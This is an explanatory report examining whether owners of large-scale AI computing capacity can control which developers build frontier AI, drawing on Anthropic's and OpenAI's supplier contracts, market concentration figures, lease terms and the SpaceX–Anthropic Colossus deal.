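# Do the owners of large-scale computing capacity have power over who builds advanced AI?

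## What compute owners control and what power over developers would mean

Compute, short for computing capacity, means the specialised chips, data centres and electricity that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. A few companies own most of the world's supply. Some of the best-known AI developers, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, own very little. They rent what they use, often from companies that build competing models. Whether compute owners can decide which developers succeed depends on how developers get their compute and on what the owners would lose by withholding it.

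### Why advanced AI needs so much compute

Developers use compute for training and inference. In training, a model processes enormous amounts of text, images and other data and adjusts its internal numbers to improve its predictions. In inference, the finished model responds to users. One response takes a tiny fraction of the computation of a training run, but a popular product has to respond to hundreds of millions of people. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) estimated that inference already accounted for most AI compute.

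Developers use so much compute for training because more compute has reliably produced better models. Researchers call this regularity a scaling law. A model's prediction error falls as a power law in the compute used to train it, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by roughly the same proportion. According to Sastry and colleagues, the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months and grew 350-million-fold in 13 years. The computation that a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years. Developers made up the difference by spending more and running more chips at once, so only those who could buy or rent tens of thousands of chips could still build the most advanced models.

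OpenAI has reported running on about 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry. The 2025 figure is enough for some 1.5 million American homes. OpenAI's computing power grew faster than its power use, about fourfold a year. Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's H100 chips that would supply the same computation. Its median estimates for the end of 2025 were 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), 1.19 million for Anthropic, about 1 million for Meta's laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* put the world total at more than 15 million in January 2026.

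A shortage of compute affects a developer's customers. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, became a hit in 2025, and the company did not have enough compute to meet demand. It limited free use of its products and raised some prices, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom's most vital resource*.

### How capacity reaches a developer

The supply chain begins with chip designers such as Nvidia and AMD, and with a single manufacturer that makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. A data-centre builder finds land and a grid connection and puts up a building with enough power and cooling. An owner fills the building with chips and operates them. The tenant at the end of the chain usually acquires no property. Companies like OpenAI and Anthropic buy reserved chip capacity, network bandwidth and storage, according to Axios' *How the currency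 of the AI economy actually works* (2026).

One deal, for the River Bend campus in Louisiana, involves most of these parties. Hut 8, a company with a bitcoin-mining background, holds the site and leased capacity there for 15 years to Fluidstack, a newer company that rents out AI computing. Google gave the deal a financial backstop, and the infrastructure supports Anthropic. A developer can also lease directly from the company that holds the site. In December 2026, Hut 8 announced an 18-year lease with an unnamed developer of frontier models, as The Block's *Hut 8 signs 18-year, $7.2 billion data center lease* (2026) reported. Anthropic now buys some chips itself and installs them in buildings that other companies operate. The Information's *Anthropic in Talks to Cement Control Over More Data Centers* describes early talks over a direct lease of up to one gigawatt, part of an effort to depend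 less on cloud companies. So "the owner" may be two companies, one with the building and one with the chips. A tenant that owns its chips can in principle move them if it finds another building with power.

Most developers still rent computing capacity. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, attribute this to the large upfront cost of building it and to economies of scale.

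The largest owners, known as hyperscalers, are Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and, on some counts, Oracle. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* sorts their use of chips into cloud rental, research and models of their own, and AI inside their other products, such as search and advertising. The mix varies widely. Oracle mainly rents its AI chips out, while Meta has mainly used its chips itself and had no cloud division when Epoch AI described it. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic, Meta reportedly discussing $10B data center leasing deal* (2026) suggests that this may be changing. SpaceX, which acquired the AI developer xAI and its data centres, already rents capacity to outsiders.

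Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, Lambda and Fluidstack, are newer companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. They generally have no frontier model of their own to protect, but they do need to keep large customers satisfied. Those customers include hyperscalers such as Microsoft, which rents capacity from neoclouds and rents it out to its own clients. A company can therefore be both a customer and a supplier of computing capacity.

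### What counts as power

Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, a property Sastry and colleagues call excludability. Anyone can copy a published algorithm, but a chip can do only so much computation at a time, and the company that holds it controls its network connection and power supply.

An owner of computing capacity has power over who builds advanced AI when it can change what a developer is able to build, or how soon, at a loss it is willing to accept. Being able to disconnect a customer is not enough. If an owner refuses to supply a developer, but the developer signs with another supplier within weeks and its next model arrives on schedule, the refusal has changed nothing, however many chips the owner has. If refusing would cripple the developer but would also lose the owner a customer it could not replace, the developer can reasonably doubt that the owner will ever refuse.

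The definition should include timing because, at recent rates of growth, a delay is nearly equivalent to a loss of capability. OpenAI's compute quadrupled each year in 2024 and 2025. If a developer growing at that rate expands six months late, it has half the compute on any given day that it would otherwise have had. It may catch up later, but by then a rival that stayed on schedule will have trained its next model.

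Owners can exert this power in four ways. The simplest is refusal, where the owner declines to sign or renew a contract, or cuts off an existing tenant.

Rationing means supplying a developer with less computing capacity than it asked for, or supplying it later. It is hard for outsiders to tell rationing from an ordinary queue. The Indian Express reports that Amazon and Microsoft have a backlog of demand, so if a developer waits nine months, the delay may be deliberate or may result from the backlog.

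An owner can also supply all the computing capacity a developer wants and attach conditions. According to AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose*, in the early partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI, OpenAI got computing at a fraction of its cost, and Microsoft got billions of dollars in cloud commitments and a share of OpenAI's future revenue. Governments may add their own conditions through know-your-customer (KYC) schemes, which require owners to verify who is renting large amounts of capacity.

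Finally, an owner that runs a laboratory can favour it without turning a rival down, by giving its own researchers the newest chips and renting out the rest. Economists call this foreclosure if the aim is to weaken the rival. The evidence here is also thin, because owners do not publish how they divide their chips. This is largely why Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind ranges from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

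### Gatekeepers or landlords

People who see compute owners as gatekeepers argue that compute is scarce and that a few companies own most of it. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that its place at the frontier was "substantially dependent on our ability to secure compute". The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, adds that the big cloud companies gain whether compute stays scarce, because they control the supply, or models become more efficient, because their costs fall and they sell more. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also have the data and the routes to customers that a developer needs once its model is finished. On this view, a developer can switch suppliers but will still depend on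 the big cloud companies.

The opposing claim starts from how much compute owners spend. Amazon's capital expenditure in 2025 was $128.3 billion, and Epoch AI puts AI capital spending across the industry at close to $1 trillion a year. Companies that spend on this scale have to earn a return, and idle chips earn nothing. Mathur, in *Why Google's SpaceX deal signals the rise of the AI compute landlord*, compares them with firms that lease out telecom towers and warehouses. Her example is a June 2026 agreement under which Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month for capacity that includes roughly 110,000 Nvidia chips. Epoch AI found that Google held more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, thanks to chips of its own design, yet it still sought more. SpaceX agreed to rent to Google even though it has a laboratory that competes with Google's.

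Each side is partly right but overstates its case. The 71% is split among five competing companies and includes capacity they have already leased out. None of the five can block a developer by itself. The leading developers that rent compute also don't need most of the world's chips. By the estimates above, OpenAI and Anthropic together used about a fifth of the total at the end of 2025. Epoch AI expects that the top laboratories may take a much larger share within a few years, which would leave less spare capacity for a developer that an owner had refused.

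The landlord argument confuses pressure to rent out capacity with pressure to rent to everyone. Owners need a return on their capacity, but an owner with no space left and a waiting list can turn away one applicant and lose almost nothing. The loss is serious only if no other applicant would rent as much capacity at that price, which is sometimes the case with the largest AI developers. The SpaceX agreement shows that an owner will sometimes rent to a competitor, but not whether SpaceX could have afforded to refuse.

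### Why the answer matters for catastrophic risk

Some researchers think controls on compute could stop dangerous AI development before it does harm. Sastry and colleagues point out that large training runs are hard to hide, since they need thousands of chips in buildings that draw megawatts of power. Officials can also count chips far more easily than they can track ideas or data. Sastry and colleagues want to use these properties to enforce rules against reckless or malicious development. Heim and colleagues would have compute providers act as intermediaries that keep records, verify what customers do and in some cases cut off those who break the rules. Their proposal also covers companies that mostly supply themselves, so that a developer could not escape the rules by calling its usage internal.

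Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that the approach has limits. Better algorithms and hardware steadily lower the compute a given capability requires, and some narrow models may be dangerous at small scale. Restraint that depends on the owners' own judgement also fails as soon as one adequate supplier agrees to serve a developer the others refused.

The opposite worry is that control over compute could help to put advanced AI into very few hands. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how one person or a small group might use AI far more advanced than today's to seize control of a state. One route it describes is exclusive access to such AI. The cost of developing a frontier model rises about 2.5-fold a year, so fewer organisations can afford to compete. Once AI systems can do AI research, the leading project may get far ahead of the others, and it can extend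 its lead by buying more chips. Inside the project, senior figures influence which work gets the compute.

They also give evidence against concentration. The number of groups training models near the frontier rose from four to more than twenty after 2020, and less well-funded developers can often match a frontier capability a year or two later. They judge the forces for concentration to be stronger, but this is a forecast and open to dispute. Their argument is about the leaders of AI projects, which excludes owners who only rent out compute. It applies most directly to owners that have their own laboratories and could stop renting to rivals just as their own models moved ahead.

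These two concerns make it hard to say whether owners should have more or less power over developers. An owner that could stop a reckless developer could use the same means against a careful competitor. Sastry and colleagues themselves list the centralisation of power among the risks of governing AI through compute.

### How to judge a particular case

How much power a given owner has over a given developer depends on the questions below. They are in this order because the answer to an early question can make the later ones irrelevant. For instance, a developer that could replace its computing capacity within a month has little to fear from a harsh contract.

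1. Can the developer get comparable capacity elsewhere, and how long would the move take?
2. If the developer already rents from the owner, does the contract allow the owner to take the capacity back?
3. What would the owner lose by refusing, once it had put the capacity to its next best use?
4. Can investors make the owner rent its capacity out, and do they care who the tenant is?
5. What became of developers whom owners refused, or tied to exclusive deals, in the past?
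6. Does a law or a government order oblige the owner to vet the developer, to serve it or to turn it away?

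## Whether a developer can get capacity elsewhere

The harm an owner does by refusing a developer depends on how much capacity the developer loses and how long it takes to replace it. Multiplying the two gives a rough measure. A developer that goes without a quarter of its compute for a year loses three months' worth of computation, but only one week's worth if it finds a substitute in four weeks.

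The sum should include capacity the developer was counting on but does not yet have. Muppidi and Huang report in *Future in motion* that Anthropic expects to have more than 3.5 gigawatts of computing power in 2026 and aims to double that in 2027. An owner that honoured every existing contract but declined to sign new ones could still hold Anthropic back.

### Who owns the chips

Google owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Almost 4 million of these come from tensor processing units (TPUs), which Google designs itself. Microsoft owns just under 3.5 million, Amazon about 2.5 million, Meta 2.25 million and Oracle just over 1 million. Chinese companies together own just over 5% of the world total. Epoch AI now puts that total at around 20 million, compared with the 15 million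 reported in January 2026.

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of the market shares in per cent. Squaring gives large firms more weight. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and ten equal firms score 1,000. For the five hyperscalers the calculation is

25² + 17.5² + 12.5² + 11.25² + 5² ≈ 1,240.

The remaining 29% adds almost nothing to the index if many small owners hold it, and at most about 140 if none of them is bigger than Oracle. The index is therefore between about 1,240 and 1,380, about the same as in a market with seven or eight equal owners. American antitrust agencies consider a market highly concentrated when the index is above 1,800.

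By this measure ownership is only moderately concentrated, but the index treats every chip as available to rent, including those that owners keep for their own use. Epoch AI also counts rented chips toward the share of the cloud company that owns them, so a company with a large share may have very little capacity left to rent out.

A developer that needs a lot of capacity has even fewer owners to choose from. At the end of 2025 Anthropic was using about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, more than Oracle's entire fleet. Only four companies owned enough chips to supply all of that, and one of them was Meta, which has mainly kept its chips for itself. Replacing a quarter of Anthropic's capacity would have been far easier, because it would have taken only about 300,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.5% of the world's stock. But a refused developer still has to find an owner with that many chips unused, or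 nearly so.

### Anthropic's suppliers

The prospectus Anthropic filed with the US securities regulator before going public gives an unusually full account of its suppliers. Published totals for its commitments range from $518 billion to $900.9 billion, because Anthropic kept signing contracts while it revised the document and because reporters counted different things.

The lowest figure comes from a confidential draft that Reuters saw in September 2026. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reports that the draft covered six partners, with SpaceX at up to $84.5 billion. The SpaceX contract was worth nearly $45 billion in May, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026), and up to $120.5 billion when the prospectus became public in October. Between the September draft and the November version, Google's minimum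 rose from $111.1 billion to $121.3 billion and Microsoft's from $31.4 billion to $44.9 billion.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* added up the deals in the October version and got $782–807 billion. That total includes up to $86 billion in deals with Nscale and Lambda, two neoclouds missing from the September figure, and $125–150 billion of TPU capacity that Anthropic expects to receive between 2028 and 2031. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, relaying a Fortune report, got $542–567 billion by adding the same future capacity to only $417 billion of other agreements.

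Anthropic left its own total for compute commitments blank until November, when it reported $895.4 billion. It raised the figure to $900.9 billion on November 10, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Its total excludes the $125–150 billion of future TPUs. Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion comes with a right to terminate or depends on conditions such as financing or regulatory approval, which leaves about $680 billion firm. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, and most of the rest is due much later. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $451.6 billion, half the total, is due by the end of 2030.

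The table covers the seven largest suppliers with a stated sum. The November amounts come from Infobae and the contract lengths from Tom's Hardware. The shares and yearly averages are calculated from these figures.

| Supplier | Commitment | Share of the seven | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leases of TPUs) | $161.2 billion | 25% | $32 billion |
| Google | at least $121.3 billion | 19% | $17 billion |
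| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | 19% | $37 billion at full delivery |
| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | 17% | $11 billion |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | 7% | $7 billion |
| Nscale | up to $44.6 billion | 7% | start date not given |
| Lambda | $41.3 billion | 6% | start date not given |

These seven add up to about $644 billion. The other $250 billion or so in Anthropic's total goes to other suppliers, probably including Fluidstack. Muppidi and Huang report a $50 billion deal between Anthropic and Fluidstack.

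Broadcom has the largest share, but it is an unusual supplier. It produces Google's TPUs, financing companies buy them, and Anthropic leases them for five years under agreements that neither side can end without a default. If the comparison covers only the six companies that rent out computing as a service, Google and SpaceX have the largest shares of Anthropic's orders, at about 25% each, and Amazon has 23%.

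The yearly column is a better guide to what Anthropic would lose in the near term, because the contracts run for very different periods. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest will together cost $103 billion a year on average once the suppliers deliver in full. SpaceX will receive the most, at $3.1 billion a month, which is 36% of that total, or closer to a third if Nscale and Lambda are included. It is also among the suppliers least bound to keep supplying Anthropic, because it can end its contract on 90 days' notice from early 2027.

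Anthropic usually buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. If SpaceX gave notice and Anthropic needed that long to replace it, Anthropic would be short by about a third for 9 to 15 months after the notice expired, and would lose three to five months' worth of computation. At the industry's rates of growth, that would be a serious loss, but Anthropic could survive it.

It might do much better, since the SpaceX deal came together in about two months. Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown went to see Elon Musk in late March 2026, the companies announced an agreement for more than 300 megawatts in May, and capacity began to arrive that month. Another deal of that kind could start before the notice period ended. But the SpaceX deal depended on a rival that had a large block of working chips and was willing to give it up, and there are few such rivals. IDC (2026), a market-research firm, noted that Anthropic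 had chosen SpaceX over neoclouds such as CoreWeave to get a larger and more concentrated block. It took this as a sign that the wider market for Nvidia capacity did not fully meet the needs of the largest laboratories. Anthropic also approached Meta, which decided against supplying it for the time being.

Short-term rental can fill part of a gap in capacity, but it is expensive. In the third quarter of 2026, demand for Claude exceeded the capacity Anthropic had under contract, and the company bought $5 billion of short-term compute. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) links this purchase to the company's move from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. At that pace, short-term purchases would total $20 billion a year, a little over half of what the SpaceX contract will cost at full delivery, and they would buy fewer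 chips per dollar. Anthropic could afford this for a while because it had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. A developer without such reserves would have to cut back its research or its service to customers.

### OpenAI's suppliers

The same calculation is much rougher for OpenAI, because it has filed for a share sale only confidentially and has published no comparable list. Its main suppliers in 2026 were Microsoft (which once had exclusive rights to supply it), Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. The largest contract with a public price is Oracle's, at $300 billion over five years. Observer's *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI’s Chip Alliances* (2025) lists it alongside agreements for 6 gigawatts with AMD and 10 gigawatts with Nvidia.

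The Oracle contract averages $60 billion a year. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending only about $50 billion on compute from all suppliers in 2026, so Oracle must still have had most of the promised capacity to deliver. If OpenAI pays Oracle $60 billion a year, it would have to spend $240 billion a year on compute, nearly five times its 2026 budget, to keep Oracle's share as low as a quarter. Unless its spending grows that much or Oracle delivers far less than planned, OpenAI will depend on its largest supplier more than Anthropic does on any of its own.

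The AMD and Nvidia agreements change this less than their size suggests. Together they cover 16 gigawatts, more than eight times what OpenAI was running at the end of 2025. But both companies design chips, and somebody still has to house and power the chips. Some of the chips may end up in the data centres of Oracle or another cloud company, in which case adding up the deals would count the same capacity twice.

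An owner's refusal would therefore mainly limit OpenAI's growth. If Oracle stopped building for it, OpenAI would keep the computing capacity it already had from others but lose the expansion it had been counting on.

### Terms for small developers

A startup that trains small models needs few chips, so no single owner could keep it out by refusing to rent to it, as long as others would rent to it on terms it could meet. Those terms have become much stricter. *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, an October 2026 Wall Street Journal article in the Hindustan Times, reports that a company could once rent a cluster of AI chips from Amazon without a multiyear commitment or a large deposit. Cloud providers now ask for multiyear contracts, often with as much as 30% of the cost upfront, and sometimes for a guarantor who will pay if the startup cannot.

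On a three-year contract, a 30% deposit is nearly eleven months' rent. A startup must pay this before it has trained anything, and it has to guess years ahead how many chips it will need. If it orders too many, it may go bankrupt, and if it orders too few, it may have to turn customers away. Anthropic also has to guess, but it can borrow tens of billions of dollars based on its forecasts.

Very small orders can be hard to place. In 2025 a startup backed by Y Combinator, an investor in young companies, needed 120 chips for a two-month training run and could not find a suitable contract. Y Combinator has since set up a cluster for its own startups. Other investors reserve chips and rent them to the companies they fund, or guarantee those companies' contracts. Radical Ventures, a firm that invests in AI, tells its compute suppliers about a startup before deciding whether to invest, so that capacity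 will be available if it does. In this way, some of the power to choose among small developers has passed from chip owners to well-connected investors.

Capacity in an unfinished data centre is a less reliable alternative than capacity in a working one, because some of it never becomes available. Arcee, a startup that builds open-source models, had secured money and computing capacity from one partner, but the deal collapsed when the partner's data centre fell behind schedule. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, told the Journal that owners had cancelled many announced projects or built them much smaller than promised.

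### How tight the market is

The hourly price of an Nvidia H100 on a one-year contract rose 60% in the year to October 2026, according to figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis that the Journal used. The H100 went on sale in 2022, and ageing computer hardware normally gets cheaper, so a rise of that size means that buyers who could not get newer chips were competing for old ones. Anthropic told investors that customers had consistently wanted more than its compute could serve, and in November it said that short-term capacity cost much more than capacity on long contracts.

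There are also signs of spare capacity. In December 2026 The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cited brokers who believed some AI startups had committed to more servers than they needed. The Journal had already found startups reselling capacity after expected demand failed to appear, and others signing for more than they needed as insurance.

These reports are compatible. When owners insist on long contracts, customers have to order for needs they cannot predict, and some order too much. Their surplus can appear on the market while other developers are still queueing. This surplus is probably more useful to small developers, since a startup's leftover servers would not replace several hundred megawatts in one place. The December evidence is also weaker than the October evidence, because it rests on brokers' impressions rather than prices. A fall in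 one-year rents would be much better evidence that developers were gaining choices.

### What slows a switch

A developer's software may not run well on the vacant capacity it finds. Engineers write a model in a general framework, and a compiler translates it into instructions for a particular chip. They then tune the most heavily used operations by hand and decide how to divide the model among thousands of chips, based on each chip's memory and the network between them. Nvidia's chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips differ in their instructions, memory and networks. A developer may get a model running on a new chip within days but need much longer to make it run efficiently.

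Two fleets with equal numbers of H100-equivalents may not be equally useful. Epoch AI bases the conversion on each chip's maximum arithmetic speed, and warns that differences in memory, bandwidth and software stability can make an H100-equivalent more or less useful in practice. The conversion works best for training and is less reliable for a developer that needs to replace inference capacity.

Anthropic has already done much of this work. It built a software layer that distributes its workloads among Trainium, TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD chips, so it can use capacity from almost any large owner. A developer whose software runs only on Nvidia chips can't use Google's TPUs, which make up almost a fifth of the world's AI compute, but it can move between most neoclouds with little rewriting because they mainly rent out Nvidia chips.

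A developer can move its data to another cloud fairly quickly, but its customers are harder to move. A petabyte, or a million gigabytes, takes about 22 hours to transfer at 100 gigabits per second, so 20 petabytes would take less than three weeks. Mint's *Explained* reports that 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through its relationships with the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If Anthropic fell out with one of them, new chips elsewhere would not replace the sales it made through that cloud's store.

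The longest delays come when no vacant building exists and somebody has to find power for a new one. In July 2026, the data-centre company TeraWulf reported that it had leased out about 401 megawatts in Kentucky for twenty years, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. TeraWulf will deliver the capacity in stages across 2027 and 2028. If an owner withdrew a quarter of Anthropic's 3.5 gigawatts, Anthropic would need more than two campuses of that size to replace it.

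Neoclouds and former bitcoin miners can often deliver capacity sooner than Amazon or Microsoft because they already hold land and grid connections. This is a check on the hyperscalers' power, but the supply of such sites is limited. In June 2026 the federal energy regulator ordered all six grid operators under its authority to justify or reform their rules for connecting large electricity users, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. Anthropic has reportedly avoided the wait for a grid connection in part by committing $3.4 billion to gas-fired generators.

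### Owning the supply, and who supplies the owners

A developer can try to depend less on the owners of computing capacity by controlling more of the supply chain itself. Anthropic does this through an arrangement it calls Anthropic Direct, in which it leases the chips and partners run the buildings. Epoch AI describes an early form of the plan, in which Anthropic arranged more than a gigawatt of TPU systems and five data centres from Fluidstack. Lenders provided roughly $35 billion for the chips, much of it before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply in 2026, so a developer with good prospects could evidently raise the money before it had the income.

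Broadcom promised the lenders that it would cover much of the debt if Anthropic stopped paying, and it made a similar promise in October 2026 for a further $63 billion, with a maximum liability of about $43 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. Anthropic has reduced its dependence on the cloud companies by relying more on Broadcom, a chip supplier.

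Anthropic also still depends on Google, because the leased chips are TPUs, which Google designs. Google-designed chips make up 44% of the commitments in the table above, counting both the Broadcom leases and Google's own contract, and the further TPUs due from 2028 would raise that share above half. Google could not easily interfere with chips that Anthropic has already leased. It has more influence over the next generation, because Anthropic would need time to move that much work to other chips.

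Developers can also design their own chips. The Information reports that OpenAI has been in talks to install its chip, Jalapeño, in an SB Energy data centre. That would make OpenAI less dependent on Nvidia, but it would still need a data centre to house the chips and a factory to make them.

Developers that want Nvidia's chips compete for them with the companies they rent computing capacity from. Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers accounted for around half of Nvidia's revenue from its leading AI chips in 2023–2025. According to Financial Express, Anthropic warned investors that many of its rivals have far more money, their own chip designs and long-standing relationships with the main hardware suppliers. When chips are scarce, Nvidia affects which owners can expand by choosing whose orders to fill first. It also helps finance some of its large customers. However, Nvidia has an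 interest in keeping more than one buyer in business, because Google and Amazon are developing replacements for its products.

Almost every alternative depends on the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the main maker of the most advanced chips. Anthropic told investors that efforts to build enough capacity outside Taiwan are at an early stage and may not reduce this dependence much in the foreseeable future. Anthropic's software can move work between chips from four designers, which protects the company if one of them turns it away. This flexibility would help little if TSMC's production fell, because all four designers would have fewer chips to sell.

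## Whether an owner can take rented capacity back

The rental contract determines how easily an owner can take chips back from a developer and how easily the developer can leave. A developer can bargain by threatening to leave, but this gives it little leverage over the owner if it must keep paying anyway.

### Terms that protect each side

The stated length of a contract is a poor guide to the tenant's security. If either side can end a three-year contract on 90 days' notice, the tenant can count on only the next 90 days. A one-year contract that neither side can end early is safer for its first nine months, while more than 90 days remain. Some agreements cannot be cancelled during an initial period but allow notice after it, so the earliest exit is the end of that period plus the notice period.

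A notice period fully protects a developer only if it gives the developer enough time to find other capacity, and 90 days is far shorter than the 12 to 18 months that Anthropic usually allows.

Owners often make tenants pay for a minimum amount of capacity whether they use it or not. This committed spend gives the owner a steady income and takes away the tenant's best threat, which is to leave, because the tenant would still have to pay. It does not necessarily entitle the tenant to a given number of chips on a given date, which the owner has to promise separately.

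Even a non-cancellable contract usually lets one side leave if the other commits a serious breach and fails to correct it in time. An owner that wants its chips back has a reason to look for a breach. Acceptable-use clauses, which forbid activities such as attacking other computers, can make one easier to find. These clauses are awkward for an AI developer because it may have to answer for what millions of users do with its models. If a clause forbids "harm" without defining it, whether the developer has breached it depends largely on who decides what counts as harm.

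How well a contract protects a developer's access to capacity also depends on the penalty for breaking it. Squire Patton Boggs, a law firm, warns in *Making GPUs Work for You* that blanket limits on liability can leave the innocent party with large uncompensated losses after a breach. If the limit is low, an owner can break even a non-cancellable contract fairly cheaply. Even full compensation, if it arrives only after a lawsuit, may come too late to help a developer whose rival has already released a competing model.

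Morgan Lewis' *Contracting for Cloud Computing Capacity* (2026) adds that, as capacity becomes scarcer, cloud agreements may give the provider flexibility and leave the customer uncertain. The firm advises customers to check force majeure clauses, which excuse a party that can't perform because of events outside its control. If such a clause covers predictable shortages, an owner can deliver late without breaking the contract. Both firms sell advice on these agreements, so they have an interest in stressing the dangers, but the clauses they describe would make rationing easy to defend.

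### Hold-up

Economists call it hold-up when one party has committed itself to a deal and the other exploits that dependence to extract better terms. In a hypothetical case, a developer rents a cluster for $100 million a month. If the lease ended without warning, the developer would need six months to replace the cluster and would lose $40 million in profit each month, a total of $240 million. At renewal, the owner could therefore ask for almost $240 million above the market rent, and the developer would still do better to pay.

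The owner has committed itself too, by building a data center and filling it with chips for one very large customer. If it needed three months to find another tenant, it would lose $300 million in rent, and the developer could use that to demand a discount. In this case, the developer has slightly more bargaining power. If chips became so scarce that the owner could find a new tenant in two weeks, it would lose only about $50 million and would have much more bargaining power under the same contract.

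A notice period reduces the risk for both sides, but not equally. With 90 days' notice, the owner in the first version of the example could find a new tenant before the old one left and lose nothing, while the developer would still go three months without the cluster and lose $120 million. A clause that gives both sides the same right can therefore favour whichever side can replace the other faster.

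A long non-cancellable contract prevents hold-up by fixing the terms before either side depends on the other. The problem returns when the contract ends or the developer needs more capacity than it ordered.

### Why SpaceX had Colossus 1 to spare

SpaceX's agreement with Anthropic is unusually well documented because both companies described its terms in filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The agreement first covered Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis that xAI built in 2024 to train its chatbot, Grok. On May 6, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would rent the whole site, with more than 300 megawatts of power and 220,000 Nvidia chips.

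Anthropic badly needed the capacity. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said revenue and usage had grown at an 80-fold annual rate in the first quarter, although the company had planned for tenfold growth, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*.

SpaceX had capacity to spare partly because Grok had too few users. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, cites an analyst's estimate that Grok brought in less than $1 billion a year, while Anthropic was on course for more than $40 billion. Axios cites a report that xAI was using only 11% of its chips' potential, although inefficient operation may account for some of the shortfall.

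There was also a technical reason. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble connecting the site to two other campuses more than ten miles away, and that it had ageing network equipment and a mixture of chip generations. These problems are serious in training, where thousands of chips constantly exchange results and the slowest can hold up the rest. They matter less in inference, because an operator can divide users' requests among separate groups of chips. Anthropic took the site mainly for inference, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*.

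SpaceX might want the chips in Colossus 1 back if it rented them out only because Grok lacked users and Grok later became popular. If the site was a poor place to train models, SpaceX had less use for it, and a threat to reclaim it would be convincing only if another tenant was waiting. But HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO* reported that Anthropic said on May 20 it would also rent newer Nvidia chips in Colossus 2. SpaceX was training its next model, Grok 5, there, so it could use that capacity itself.

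Anthropic used its new capacity to double the five-hour usage limits on Claude Code and to stop lowering them at peak times. This pleased its customers but made Anthropic more dependent on SpaceX, because it would disappoint those customers if it lost the chips.

### Musk's claim to a right to reclaim the compute

Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, reserved the right to take back the compute leased to Anthropic if its AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". He had called Anthropic "evil" in February 2026, but the week before the deal he spent time with its senior staff to find out how they made sure that Claude was good for humanity. *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the posts in which Musk wrote that he was impressed and that "after that" he was willing to lease Colossus 1. Musk also promised to supply other AI companies that took the right steps, just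 as SpaceX launches satellites for competitors.

Musk says he vetted Anthropic, a frontier developer, by his own standards before agreeing to supply it, but it is much less certain that he would have turned it down. SpaceX had chips it was struggling to use, and analysts who spoke to Roytburg attributed the deal to the company's upcoming public share sale.

The press release did not mention the right to reclaim the compute, and Roytburg found it unclear whether the contract included it. According to the passage of SpaceX's May 20 prospectus quoted in Willison (2026), either side can end the Anthropic agreements on 90 days' notice. The passage mentions no right connected with harm. Unless the contract includes such a right, Musk's post gave SpaceX no legal power to disconnect Anthropic.

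Such a clause would matter if it applied during a non-cancellable period, or if it let SpaceX cut Anthropic off at once. Otherwise SpaceX would not need to prove harm, because it could end the deal for any reason with 90 days' notice. Willison assumed that Musk would decide what counted as harm, and called this a new kind of supply risk for Anthropic. Gene Munster, an investor whom Roytburg interviewed, thought the deal had an 80% chance of surviving two years. He worried less about the provision's wording than about Musk's habit of changing his mind.

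### A 180-day lease or a three-year contract

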